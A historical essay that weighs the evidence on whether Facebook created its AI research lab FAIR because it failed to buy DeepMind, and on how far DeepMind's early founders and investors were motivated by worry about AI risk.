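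Google's purchase also left Facebook with fewer people to ask for advice. LeCun once jokingly called deep learning a conspiracy between himself, Hinton and Bengio. When Facebook wanted help, it called LeCun and Bengio, the two Google had not hired. Google had won Hinton over with computing power that universities lacked. According to MIT Technology Review, it had asked him whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Facebook needed something that would appeal to his colleagues in the same way.

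### How people explained the laboratory at the time

Most of the reporters who covered FAIR's launch wrote about Google. On 11 December 2013, two days after the announcement, The Information published Efrati's story "Facebook, Google in 'Deep Learning' Arms Race". He wrote that the big technology companies were fighting over a once-obscure field with only a handful of experts. Lever wrote that Facebook's move "follows Google's forays into artificial intelligence" and gave Google's purchase of DNNresearch as the main example. Neal, in *The artificial intelligence arms race in Silicon Valley is on*, described Facebook as, if anything, late. MIT Technology Review's September article had also circulated under the headline *Facebook Chases Google's Deep Learning with New Research Group*.

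Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody outside the negotiations knew that Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind until Efrati reported it on 26 January 2014, so reporters in December could not have offered the attempt as an explanation. Lawrence, who wrote in The Conversation that Zuckerberg was responding to the purchase of DNNresearch, was at the conference and knew LeCun well, but he had no more access to the talks than the others. "Follows" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that Facebook acted because of Google or only that it acted later.

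No Facebook executive in these reports gives Google as the reason. Zuckerberg mentioned no competitor in AI in his opening remarks to investors, and Schroepfer talked about the news feed. Their silence is not surprising, since companies seldom admit to copying a rival, but it means the case for Google as the motive rests on timing, Facebook's hires and the judgement of outsiders. The evidence that Facebook had started work before it lost DeepMind is much firmer, because it comes from Facebook's own executives at the time.

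The idea of a general rush persisted even after the DeepMind bid became public. Marginally Interesting (2014), a machine-learning researcher's blog, listed the purchase of DNNresearch and the hiring of LeCun as examples of the same heavy investment by companies. If that is right, Facebook may have been reacting to all its competitors hiring the same few dozen people, rather than to any one rival.

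### LeCun's account of why Zuckerberg called

LeCun gave his most useful explanation to The Daily Beast about a week after his appointment. He said Ranzato had very quickly got "really good results on some problems that Facebook was interested in". Zuckerberg was "kind of really impressed by how this worked", and decided that maybe it was time to create a research laboratory and that maybe it should focus on AI.

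This explanation for FAIR has nothing to do with DeepMind and little to do with Google, except that Google had trained Ranzato. If LeCun's account is accurate, Zuckerberg thought of having a research laboratory before he thought that AI might be its subject. Someone who wanted a replacement for DeepMind would have started with AI. But LeCun was speaking casually, and two "maybes" are weak evidence.

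LeCun is a better witness to Zuckerberg's thinking than any of the journalists, since the two men had discussed the laboratory within the previous few months. But Zuckerberg was trying to hire him, and telling LeCun that the work of his former student Ranzato had inspired the job would have flattered him. Zuckerberg also might not have told him that another scientist had just said no. LeCun's account shows that Ranzato's results were one of the reasons, or at least that Zuckerberg gave them as one, but not that they were the only reason.

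The two explanations also fit together quite well. Ranzato's success would have shown Zuckerberg that a few good researchers could achieve a lot at Facebook in a short time, so building a laboratory would have seemed a sensible alternative to buying one. Hassabis's refusal could then have led Zuckerberg to build one.

Twelve years later, LeCun discussed the same events over lunch in Paris with Heikkilä, a Financial Times journalist. In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä writes that by 2013 deep learning was clearly going to work, that Google had just started Google Brain and would buy DeepMind a year later, and that "it was also then that Mark Zuckerberg called". This passage is Heikkilä's narration and doesn't quote LeCun, so it doesn't show that he thought Google or DeepMind prompted the call. Heikkilä also doesn't give any of these events as the reason for it. The dates are loose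 too, as Google had started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind in January 2014, soon after LeCun took the job at Facebook.

LeCun's own words in that part of the interview are about other things. He remembered that Zuckerberg had invited him to dinner at home, and he described Facebook as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche" where money was "clearly not going to be a problem". His memory of Facebook as a blank slate counts slightly against the view that FAIR simply grew out of the September team.

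Heikkilä also reports that LeCun set three conditions, all of which Zuckerberg accepted: LeCun would keep his job at New York University, he would not move to California, and Facebook would make the laboratory's results public. Zuckerberg's remark in 2024 that not getting "this closed lab" led to Facebook's open approach suggests that Facebook may have accepted the third condition because it had lost DeepMind. But Narayanan had already said in September that the AI team's general research would be public. Facebook was therefore prepared to publish before either LeCun or Hassabis gave his answer, though LeCun made openness a firm commitment for a much larger enterprise.

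### A product team is not a laboratory

Defenders of the DeepMind explanation can accept all this and reply that it dates the wrong group, because the eight people who wanted to improve the news feed were not FAIR. LeCun told The Daily Beast that a research laboratory was "not something that Facebook has done so far". *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduced his announcement, in which he wrote that Facebook had created a new laboratory with a long-term goal. He did not present it as an expansion of an existing team. He told Lever that it would be the largest research facility of its kind in the world, limited only by the number of smart people it could hire.

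Schroepfer's recollections support the reply. According to *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020), he had pushed to create FAIR at a company that was at first reluctant to have such a laboratory. An AI team whose top priority was the news feed still fit the company's old habit of tying research to products. Facebook abandoned that habit between September and December, and the failure of its talks with DeepMind may be the reason. Facebook's forming the AI team before the talks failed does not rule this out.

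There is a good answer to this that doesn't involve DeepMind. Deep learning researchers were scarce, and most of the best were academics who did not want to spend their time adjusting a news feed. LeCun told Popular Science that a company that wants top talent has to offer an ambitious laboratory with long-term goals, some freedom and a great deal of openness. He had turned Facebook down at least twice before it met his terms. Facebook could have begun with ordinary commercial aims, found that it couldn't hire the people it needed for an ordinary product team, and set up a research laboratory because they would join one. On this reading, Zuckerberg's competition with Google for staff explains the laboratory as well as the team.

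Facebook's existing team was also closer to a research laboratory than "eight people and a news feed" suggests. Facebook had promised public research in September, and by October Zuckerberg was calling the group's work world-class research. Ranzato describes himself as a co-founder of FAIR who had a critical role in its hiring and first objectives, which suggests that LeCun did not start from nothing. People often overstate their roles in CVs, but Taigman's profile describes a similar role for him. FAIR was also still fairly small roughly two years later, when Popular Science counted about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers there, fewer people than DeepMind had employed when Facebook tried to buy it.

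Zuckerberg's October remarks are weaker evidence of what he wanted in September, because he may have been talking to Hassabis when he made them. We would expect someone who had heard about DeepMind's ambitions and hoped to buy the company to speak of "world-class artificial intelligence research". Narayanan's remarks are better evidence because they are earlier and more modest.

Facebook and DeepMind may already have been talking when Zuckerberg started the September team. Page approached DeepMind in June, and DeepMind brought in Facebook as a second bidder, but no account gives the date of Facebook's first conversation with DeepMind. If they talked in the summer, Zuckerberg could have started the team partly because DeepMind had impressed him, or as insurance in case he could not buy it. DeepMind would then have influenced his decision to start the team, even though Facebook had not yet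 lost the bidding.

I would expect such an influence to leave traces, though, and the September team has none.

Facebook's team looked like a small version of Google's. Schroepfer and Narayanan talked about feeds, photographs and very large networks, and they hired a man from Google Brain who had worked on vision and speech. Neither of them mentioned reinforcement learning, which was DeepMind's speciality, or general intelligence, which was its stated aim.

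### What the dates settle

Facebook took up deep learning before it lost DeepMind, so that loss can't have been the reason. By 20 September it had formed the team, hired Ranzato and promised to publish general research, and its talks with DeepMind had not yet failed. Ranzato must have agreed to leave Google some time before he arrived, so Facebook had probably decided to form the team by the summer.

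The dates do not show that Google was the reason. Google acted before Facebook, as it must have to be the cause, but so did Microsoft, and Facebook had problems with its news feed that would have existed without either company. The dates also do not show how large or ambitious a group Facebook would have built if it had stopped at the September team.

The decision to create a laboratory is harder to date. According to LeCun, it came after Ranzato had been at Facebook long enough to get results, which means late September at the earliest. LeCun had accepted the job by 9 December, so the decision was made within a period of about ten weeks. Hassabis probably refused during the same period, and neither LeCun nor anyone at Facebook has said whether Zuckerberg first spoke of a laboratory before or after that refusal.

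## Whether Facebook would have built the lab without DeepMind

The dates don't settle the question, but a comparison with other companies can help. Several took up deep learning in the same years without having tried and failed to buy DeepMind. If they built laboratories anyway, Facebook probably had enough reason to build one too.

"Without DeepMind" could mean that DeepMind was never founded, so Facebook never heard of it or bid for it, or that Facebook bid for it and won. The objection to counting FAIR as an independent case concerns the first possibility, so evidence about what would have happened if Zuckerberg had bought the company is not relevant to it.

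Whether Facebook created FAIR, when it did so, who directed the lab and what form it took are separate questions, and DeepMind may have mattered to some but not others.

### Companies that had not lost DeepMind

Microsoft took up deep learning before DeepMind existed. According to Microsoft's *Deng receives prestigious IEEE Technical Achievement Award*, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research credited Li Deng and his collaborators with pioneering deep networks for speech recognition in 2009. In Microsoft Research's *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, Lee's colleague Behrooz Chitsaz reported 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best older programs and about 30% less processing time. By 2013 Microsoft had more than 65 researchers with doctorates working on deep learning, according to Dataconomy (2014), about eight times as many people as in Facebook's September team.

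Deng's group at Microsoft developed within Microsoft Research, which dates from 1991, rather than in a new laboratory founded for this work. The biography printed with Deng's talk *Recent Advances in Deep Learning at Microsoft* calls the research he led "application-focused". IBM's history was probably similar, though the evidence is thin. Brian Kingsbury, of IBM's Watson Research Center, reviewed the new speech methods with Deng and Hinton in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, so IBM's speech researchers knew these methods well by 2013. But IBM had run research laboratories for decades, and there is no founding date to compare with FAIR's.

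Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the closest match to Facebook. According to Yang and Yu's *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, its researchers had been putting deep learning into products, including voice search, image search and advertising, since July 2012. In January 2013, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, announced an Institute of Deep Learning, which he hoped would rank with Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The Register (2013) reported in April that Kai Yu, Baidu's director of multimedia, had been in Cupertino, California, to hire the first researcher for a laboratory there. Yu said he had "a really big dream" of simulating the intelligence of the human brain.

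The institute's history also resembles Mallaby's account of Facebook. Baidu lost the auction for Hinton's company to Google in December 2012, and Li announced the institute a month later. Baidu already used deep learning in its products, so the defeat cannot have started that work, but it may have raised Li's ambitions. If it did, losing a small team of researchers to Google could lead a company to build a large laboratory even when the team was not DeepMind.

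Baidu later opened a second, more famous laboratory in Silicon Valley. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had started Google Brain, and grouped the new laboratory with the old institute and a third laboratory for big data. Dataconomy reported that Baidu expected to hire 150 to 200 people by the end of 2015. Ng's laboratory is much weaker evidence than the institute, because Baidu opened it after Facebook had hired LeCun and Google had bought DeepMind, and could have been reacting to either.

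Yahoo took a more modest course in October 2013, when it bought LookFlow, an image-recognition start-up, for an undisclosed sum. According to *Yahoo buys image-recognition startup for Flickr* (2013), LookFlow's five engineers went to work on Flickr, Yahoo's photo-sharing service. The founders wrote in a statement printed by The Next Web (2013) that they would also help Yahoo "build a new deep learning group". Nothing in the statement suggests open-ended research, and Yahoo never became a leading AI company.

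### Whether the comparison is fair

The examples of Microsoft and IBM show that large companies wanted deep learning, but not that a company without a research division would create one. Facebook had to decide whether to pay for research at all. MIT Technology Review called LeCun's laboratory "Facebook's first significant investment in fundamental research". Deng didn't need such a decision because Microsoft had already made it about twenty years earlier.

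Only Baidu and Yahoo were in a similar position, and they chose differently. Baidu announced a laboratory with grand aims, while Yahoo acquired a few engineers to work on a product. Two cases are too few to show how often a web company would have done what Facebook did. They are also not a random sample, because articles about the race for deep learning tend to leave out companies that did nothing. Apple, for example, was richer than any of these companies but did not appoint a director of AI research until 2016.

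Baidu's example is also less clear than Li's announcement makes it sound. Yang and Yu described the institute mostly by listing the products its work had improved, and a company can easily call a product group an institute and compare it with Bell Labs. By the time MIT Technology Review visited FAIR, it had 50 researchers, many working on problems with no immediate use, and was expected to grow to 100. Of the other companies, only Google had clearly set up anything like that from scratch before December 2013.

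The comparison does support the narrower claim that Facebook would almost certainly have had a deep-learning group even if DeepMind had never existed. All these companies took up deep learning within a few years of one another, and they had common reasons to do it. In an interview that Dataconomy quoted, Ng attributed the trend to data, saying that everyone had more of it and that deep learning was the best tool for using it. Facebook had at least as much data as any of them, and its September team was a deep-learning group.

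Facebook would probably also have built a separate research laboratory without DeepMind, though the evidence for this is weaker. Ranzato's quick results impressed Zuckerberg, and the best researchers did not want to join a product team. But the company had long avoided this kind of research, and a web company could stop at a product group, as Yahoo did. About 80% might be a reasonable estimate of the chance that Facebook would have built a laboratory within a few years, but that number is a judgement.

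Facebook's own later accounts add little. The Next Web (2020) reported that FAIR began after Zuckerberg and Schroepfer identified AI as critical to the company's long-term future, and LeCun told the site they were "100% right". Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* credits Zuckerberg with deciding "very early on" to put a fundamental research laboratory at the centre of the company's AI work. Neither account explains why he made that decision, and the company would have had no reason to mention its failed attempt to buy DeepMind while celebrating its own foresight.

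According to the Meta anniversary article, Andrew Bosworth, a longtime Facebook executive, taught Zuckerberg about AI at Harvard, when people thought neural networks were "a dead end". So Zuckerberg did not start Facebook believing in them. Something convinced him later, but the ImageNet result, Google's photo search, or Ranzato's work could have done so without Hassabis.

### How much later

There is very little evidence about timing. Without the refusal, Zuckerberg might have left the September team alone for a while and enlarged it only after it had done more. Or he might have hurried anyway, since Google was hiring people he wanted.

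A sensible guess is that, without DeepMind, the laboratory would have come about a year later. The main neural-network conference met once a year, in December, and Zuckerberg used the 2013 meeting to announce the laboratory and recruit for it. If he had not been ready, his next chance to meet so many of these researchers in one place would have been in December 2014. The delay could have been shorter, since he did not need a conference to announce a laboratory, as Baidu's announcements in January and May show. It could have been much longer if Facebook had been as slow as Apple, but Facebook already had a team and Apple seems not to have had a comparable one.

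DeepMind may even have delayed FAIR. While Zuckerberg hoped to buy a complete laboratory, he had less reason to build one. If Facebook first called LeCun in the summer, its negotiations with Hassabis might have delayed a serious offer to LeCun. There is no direct evidence for this, but the dates fit it about as well as they fit the idea that DeepMind's refusal made Zuckerberg act sooner.

### LeCun and his terms

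Facebook would probably have turned to LeCun even without DeepMind, since Hinton was already at Google and Ranzato had been LeCun's student. It is less clear whether LeCun would have accepted.

LeCun had refused Schroepfer and, at first, Zuckerberg. He told Ball that he saw himself as an academic in the long term and was working on computational neuroscience and robotics, which he thought he could not do in industry. He accepted once Facebook agreed to let him stay at the university part-time and not move.

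The arrangement was convenient for both sides. Facebook's New York office was at 770 Broadway, up the street from the university's Courant Institute, where LeCun would continue his academic research. At Facebook he would lead projects easier to do in industry. He stepped down as director of the Center for Data Science but kept his students and postdoctoral researchers.

Accounts of LeCun's terms differ slightly. Mallaby gives two conditions, while Heikkilä reported three in the Financial Times. Some of the difference may depend on whether keeping his professorship in New York and not moving to California count as one condition or two. Publication is the condition that matters for FAIR's character. LeCun did not mention it to Ball as something he had bargained for, and he told Popular Science that openness "lined up" with Facebook's own philosophy. He may have asked for openness and met no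 resistance, which would explain why it is a condition in one account and an agreement in another.

Zuckerberg might have been more willing to accept these terms because Hassabis had just turned him down. But the terms were modest, and other companies accepted similar ones. According to IEEE Spectrum, Ng still taught a class at Stanford while he ran Baidu's research, and Bengio divided his time between his university and a data-mining company. LeCun also gave Ball a business reason for a New York laboratory. The city had many people with experience of industrial research, and some Europeans would move to New York but not to California. Facebook would probably have agreed to all of this even if it had not lost DeepMind.

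If LeCun had kept refusing, Facebook could have tried the people he recommended, or perhaps Ng, who was willing to take such a job five months later. The laboratory would have had different staff, because LeCun attracted old colleagues besides Fergus. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, became a consultant in November 2014, and Léon Bottou, who had built neural-network software with LeCun since 1987, left Microsoft for FAIR in March 2015.

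### The announcement

LeCun announced the laboratory on his Facebook page on Monday 9 December 2013. Drobnis and Lever reported that he would direct it from January, that it would have teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, and that it would partner with his university's Center for Data Science. His aim was "bringing about major advances in artificial intelligence", a more ambitious goal than improving the news feed.

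Zuckerberg and Schroepfer both attended the Lake Tahoe conference. Braun (2013), in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, wrote that Zuckerberg joined a panel discussion at the deep-learning workshop and that Facebook announced the news about LeCun at a party. Braun, a machine-learning researcher who was not there, pieced this together from social networks. He found it "pretty remarkable" that Zuckerberg had come at all. Lawrence, who was there, wrote in The Conversation that Zuckerberg spent the rest of his time recruiting researchers.

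A chief executive does not usually do this for a small product team, so by December the laboratory mattered a great deal to Zuckerberg. Losing DeepMind a few weeks earlier could explain that. So, equally well, could the competition for AI talent at the time, which Meta called "fierce" on FAIR's tenth anniversary. The handful of people he needed were all at Lake Tahoe, where Google had bought Hinton's company a year before.

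### An open laboratory

FAIR published nearly everything it did. LeCun told Popular Science that it also released much of its code, and that no company, however big, could solve the problem of intelligence alone. Zuckerberg partly credits the loss of DeepMind for this openness, in the "closed lab" remark that Fortune recorded in 2024.

Zuckerberg was comparing what happened with what would have happened if he had bought DeepMind. His remark is therefore evidence that buying the company would have made Facebook's research less open, but not that FAIR became open because of DeepMind. If DeepMind had never existed, he would not have owned a closed laboratory either, and he could have hired the same academics, who would have wanted to publish for the same reasons.

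Publishing was also common in the field. Researchers from Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto wrote the 2013 review of speech recognition together, although Microsoft and IBM were competitors. Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley later released open-source AI software. FAIR was probably more open than these companies, but it was extending an existing practice.

DeepMind was also less closed than Zuckerberg's phrase suggests. After Google bought the company, LeCun's team worked with researchers at DeepMind and Twitter to improve Torch, a free software library for building neural networks. The collaboration might have been harder if Facebook had owned DeepMind, but DeepMind's researchers were evidently allowed to share some of what they made.

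It is easier to believe that DeepMind influenced FAIR's ambitions, given what Zuckerberg asked of LeCun after listening to Hassabis. However, Yu had talked in April, months before Facebook's bid, about simulating the intelligence of the brain, and LeCun needed no encouragement. He told Ball that he wanted to create intelligent machines and understand human intelligence, and that each would help with the other, as building aeroplanes had helped people understand how birds fly. He also thought machines as intelligent as people were far away.

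Hiring LeCun would have given Facebook a laboratory with those aims even if Zuckerberg had never met Hassabis. DeepMind may have made Zuckerberg more generous in funding it, but nobody outside the company knows what budget he had in mind before the talks, so the effect on FAIR's size is a guess.

### If Facebook had bought DeepMind

If Zuckerberg had accepted the safety board and Hassabis had sold to him in the autumn of 2013, Facebook would have had about 75 researchers in London and a small deep-learning team in California. It would have had much less reason to ask LeCun to build another laboratory, and LeCun would have had less reason to accept. He told Ball that people rarely get the chance to create a research lab "from scratch". A laboratory alongside DeepMind, possibly under Hassabis, would have been a less attractive offer.

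Google did not merge Google Brain and DeepMind until 2023, according to Fortune (2024), so Facebook could perhaps also have run two laboratories if it had bought DeepMind. But when Google bought DeepMind, Google Brain was more than two years old and had Hinton and a record of successful products, whereas Facebook's team was only a few months old. Facebook might have let the team grow into a second laboratory under Ranzato, or used it to put DeepMind's work into the news feed.

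If Facebook had bought DeepMind, FAIR as it was, an open laboratory under LeCun with its largest office in New York, would therefore probably not have existed. This is fairly well supported, because it follows from what Zuckerberg and LeCun each said they wanted. It also explains why Zuckerberg thinks of FAIR as what he got instead of DeepMind. He could be right about that even if he would have built FAIR had DeepMind never existed.

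This weakens the reaction view. If buying DeepMind would have prevented FAIR, it follows only that one laboratory would have replaced the other. To show that FAIR depended on DeepMind, someone would have to show that Zuckerberg would not have wanted a laboratory if he had never had the chance to buy one.

### What evidence would settle it

The most useful document would be a dated message between Zuckerberg and LeCun. Their phone call about creating a research lab must also have left a record in someone's calendar or email. If the call came after Hassabis refused, the view that the lab was a reaction to DeepMind would be more plausible but still unproved, since Ranzato's results came at about the same time.

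Schroepfer could say when he began to press for a laboratory and who resisted. Ranzato could say what Facebook promised when it persuaded him to leave Google. If recruiters told him in the summer of 2013 that his team would become a research laboratory, the failed bid would have had very little to do with FAIR's creation. Fergus could say when he first heard about the project, and his hiring date would help show when LeCun had agreed to run it.

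New York University probably has records as well, because its lawyers and administrators had to approve LeCun's part-time arrangement and the partnership with Facebook. The date of an early draft would show that both sides were seriously negotiating by then. Facebook's papers on the DeepMind bid could show whether Zoufonoun and his colleagues expected to hire LeCun as well as buy DeepMind, or treated him as an alternative.

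Even complete records might not show what Zuckerberg would have wanted if he had never heard of DeepMind, because his early talks with the company could have influenced him without anyone writing it down. The best evidence would be a plan for a research laboratory from before those talks.

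## Whether DeepMind depended on people worried about AI risk

If Zuckerberg set up FAIR because he had lost DeepMind, FAIR would owe its existence to people worried about AI only if DeepMind did too. Critics of the rationalist community tend to assume that DeepMind did, because one of its founders and at least two of its investors moved in the community's circles. But someone could have invested in DeepMind whether he expected AGI to make him rich or to kill him. Only investments by people who were worried about AI would support the objection to counting FAIR as an independent case.

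### The founders

Legg's history comes closest to supporting the objection. He told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to intelligent machines. He concluded there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and has kept to that forecast for more than twenty years. In 2003 he went back to university, at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Switzerland, where he wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". Legg therefore took his starting point from an optimist, and was working towards AGI well before LessWrong opened in 2009.

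Legg's worry about AI also went back years. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is early and undated, he named the safety of advanced AI last in a list of interests that began with cognitive bias in financial markets. In 2011, when he was helping to run DeepMind, he told LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. He also thought that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part.

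Shortly before DeepMind began, Legg described on LessWrong how he would organise the work. A parent organisation would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. Meanwhile it would develop general ideas about safety, and once a team started to make serious progress, it would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible. Without his worry about AI risk, the plan would have lacked only this last step. Legg was AI-risk-influenced in the full sense, but his fear affected how he meant to build AGI more than whether he would try.

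Legg's hiring shows the same mixture. To see how job applicants reacted, he used to tell them how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said the conversations made her worry about her children's future. But Legg told TIME he was looking for people comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art, so he was testing their imagination rather than their caution.

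Hassabis came to AI earlier and by a different route. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby described him as obsessed with AI since his teens. Hassabis wrote the software for the game Theme Park at about sixteen. His boss offered him more than a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he went to Cambridge to study computer science. A year after graduating, he founded Elixir to make games that used early AI. A second *Book review* of Mallaby's history, published on Substack, dates his ambition to build AGI specifically to the end of his doctorate. By either account, he had this ambition before he looked for a partner.

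According to the same review, Hassabis might have chosen his old collaborator David Silver as that partner, but Silver still felt burned by Elixir, so Hassabis chose Legg. Legg was also his link to the circle of Kurzweil, Hutter (Legg's thesis supervisor) and Yudkowsky. If Silver had been willing, DeepMind might have begun without its most worried founder and his contacts.

Hassabis shared the worry to a degree. According to Mallaby, he likes to point out that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing the road outside DeepMind's first office, and that DeepMind was "the new Manhattan Project". He would hardly have picked that comparison without having thought about danger, though he plainly enjoys its grandeur too. The worry affected his plans. He imagined a group of elite scientists working in seclusion on safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky has credited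 him with understanding more than most people, while regretting that the two of them did not quite agree.

Mallaby went further at the Council and said that every early AI lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. This is true enough of DeepMind, but wrong about FAIR if he counts it as an early lab.

Suleyman, whom TIME calls a progressive activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis, was the founder furthest from the rationalist community and had no known ties to it. He worried about who would control the technology and what it would do to society. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Legg, the founder closest to the rationalists, at first opposed the board, which was DeepMind's most concrete safety measure.

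### How Thiel came to invest

The story that Peter Thiel met DeepMind's founders through the Singularity Summit is broadly right. The Summit was a yearly conference run by the Singularity Institute, and Thiel had a stake in both the subject and the institute. The introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a transcript of a 2024 podcast, calls him an early funder of the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis taking the stage in San Francisco in August 2010 and hesitating before the word "AGI" as he introduced his topic, different approaches to building it.

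Accounts differ on where Hassabis first talked to Thiel. Mallaby told the Council that they met at the conference, and that Thiel invited him to his house the next day. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, says they first talked at a party at Thiel's home, and that all three founders made the proper pitch a day later. Hassabis may have come to town for the Summit and talked to Thiel at the party, in which case Mallaby shortened the story.

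In both versions, Hassabis opened with chess because he knew that Thiel was a strong player. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths. He told the Times that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year, so he had picked out Thiel long before the conference and used it to reach him. Without the 2010 Summit, he would presumably have looked for another way.

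Yudkowsky's role is less clear. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is second-hand, and Mallaby left him out when telling the story to the Council. Legg knew Yudkowsky, so a personal introduction is quite possible. Yudkowsky's better-established contribution was starting the institute whose conference let a speaker propose building AGI without being ridiculed.

Thiel invested about $2 million for half of DeepMind, according to Mallaby, or about $2.25 million, according to the Times. That valued the company at about $4 million to $4.5 million. Google paid more than 100 times as much a little over three years later.

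The evidence suggests that Thiel invested in DeepMind for an ordinary investor's reasons, although he was an unusual investor. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Nosek championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make bets of that kind. Thiel reportedly stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, which also fits an investor looking for neglected bargains. If he had invested to keep AGI in safe hands, he would hardly have lost interest because the idea was becoming popular.

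Thiel has since turned against people worried about AI risk. In a lecture that Gizmodo reported, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like "Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He may have been more sympathetic in 2010, when he was helping to fund Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. But people gave to it for different reasons, and some did so because they wanted the singularity to happen.

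### The other investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had worked on Skype, is the clear example of an investor worried about AI risk. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reports that he told a conference in Copenhagen that August that an AI superior to humans would wipe out humanity, and that he had no doubt somebody would build one soon. He later co-founded two organisations that work on such risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

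Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. People sometimes name Tallinn and Thiel together as the men who funded DeepMind, which Tallinn himself has corrected. DeepMind could probably have raised his fund's money elsewhere. Tallinn also advised the founders, and may have been more useful to them as an adviser than as an investor.

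Musk came to DeepMind through Thiel, who had backed both SpaceX and Hassabis. In Mallaby's account, Musk said a colony on Mars would save humanity if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. If the story is accurate, Musk got at least part of his worry from Hassabis, so he is poor evidence that people worried about AI risk created DeepMind. He also invested after the company was already running.

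Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and the entrepreneur Scott Banister also bought shares. Horizons has no known connection to the rationalist community, and nothing suggests that it invested because of worries about AI risk.

| | Part in DeepMind | AGI-motivated | AI-risk-influenced | Tied to the rationalist community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Founder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
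| Hassabis | Founder | Yes | Partly | Through Legg |
| Suleyman | Founder | Yes | Yes, chiefly about control | No known tie |
| Thiel | First investor, about $2 million in 2010 | Mainly as a bet | Unclear | Yes, as a donor |
| Tallinn | Later investor, about 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Musk | Later investor | After meeting Hassabis | Probably after meeting Hassabis | Slight |
| Horizons Ventures | Later investor | No sign | No sign | No sign |

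Only Legg belongs firmly in all three categories. The investor most worried about AI risk held a tiny share, while the investor whose money DeepMind needed most seems to have had mainly financial motives.

### Whether Hassabis could have found the money elsewhere

Mallaby thinks Hassabis could not have raised the money elsewhere. "There was no plan B," he told the Council, since nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. The terms support this view. Half the company for $2 million was a very low price, and a founder with a better offer would not have accepted it. Hassabis had also seen what London investors were like in the 1990s, when one took him to lunch, plied him with drink and, having heard about his chess, offered him a job as a currency trader.

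An article in The Critic that is scornful of AGI claims more broadly that superintelligence was a fringe concern until Thiel, Musk, Larry Page and the rationalists put money behind it, and that Hassabis used this network to fund DeepMind. The fact that others invested later does not refute this, because people find it easier to invest once a famous investor has gone first. Horizons' investment in a later round doesn't prove that it would have funded the first.

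Hassabis might have been able to fund DeepMind without people worried about AI risk, as he had funded his earlier games company, Elixir. His colleagues there called him the Jedi for his ability to make people believe things, and when the demonstration of his game crashed at the biggest games festival, he told such a good story that the backers paid anyway. In 2010 he could have done something similar by setting up a games company with an AI laboratory inside it. That would not have been far from what DeepMind did, since it made a video game of its own and worked on Atari games. But he had already tried combining games and AI at Elixir, and by Mallaby's account he killed the company by demanding more of the technology than his engineers could deliver.

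Hassabis could also have taken a job at Google. Page's father had been an early academic researcher in AI, and Page was interested enough in the field to pursue DeepMind in 2013. Or Hassabis could have stayed in academic research until the 2012 ImageNet result made investors easier to persuade. He was so set on AI that it is hard to imagine him giving up if Thiel had said no.

But the objection to using FAIR as evidence requires only that Hassabis would have been delayed, not that he would have given up. If he had started in late 2012, Facebook would not have had a full team to bid for in the autumn of 2013, and Zuckerberg could not have reacted to losing it. Hiring would also have been much harder. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years, with talent in London that the United States was overlooking. A company founded two years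 later would have competed with Google and Microsoft for the same people.

Delay could have helped Hassabis raise the money to keep DeepMind going. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he attributes the sale to Google partly to timing, because enormous funding rounds of the sort SoftBank made famous arrived about a year too late for DeepMind. The LessWrong reviewer likewise points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could raise enough, with difficulty. But both points concern the money DeepMind needed in 2014, and they don't show that anyone would have funded its start.

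DeepMind as it stood in 2013 probably did depend on Thiel, whom Hassabis reached through people and events connected with the rationalist community. It is much more doubtful that the company depended on anyone's fear of AI. In 2010 the community's circle included both people who dreaded AGI and people who longed for it, and there were enough of the second group to fill a conference without the first. Yudkowsky himself started the institute in 2000 to speed up advanced AI, and turned to its dangers later. A Summit organised entirely by readers of Kurzweil might have brought Hassabis and Thiel together just as well.

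Defenders of the objection can answer that the two groups were never separate in practice, since Legg belonged to both. They can add that the worry helped make the subject seem serious, because a technology that might end the world is worth an investor's attention. This is psychologically plausible, and it resembles Altman's complaint about Yudkowsky. But Hassabis got Thiel's interest with a remark about chess, and nobody reports that Thiel asked about safety.

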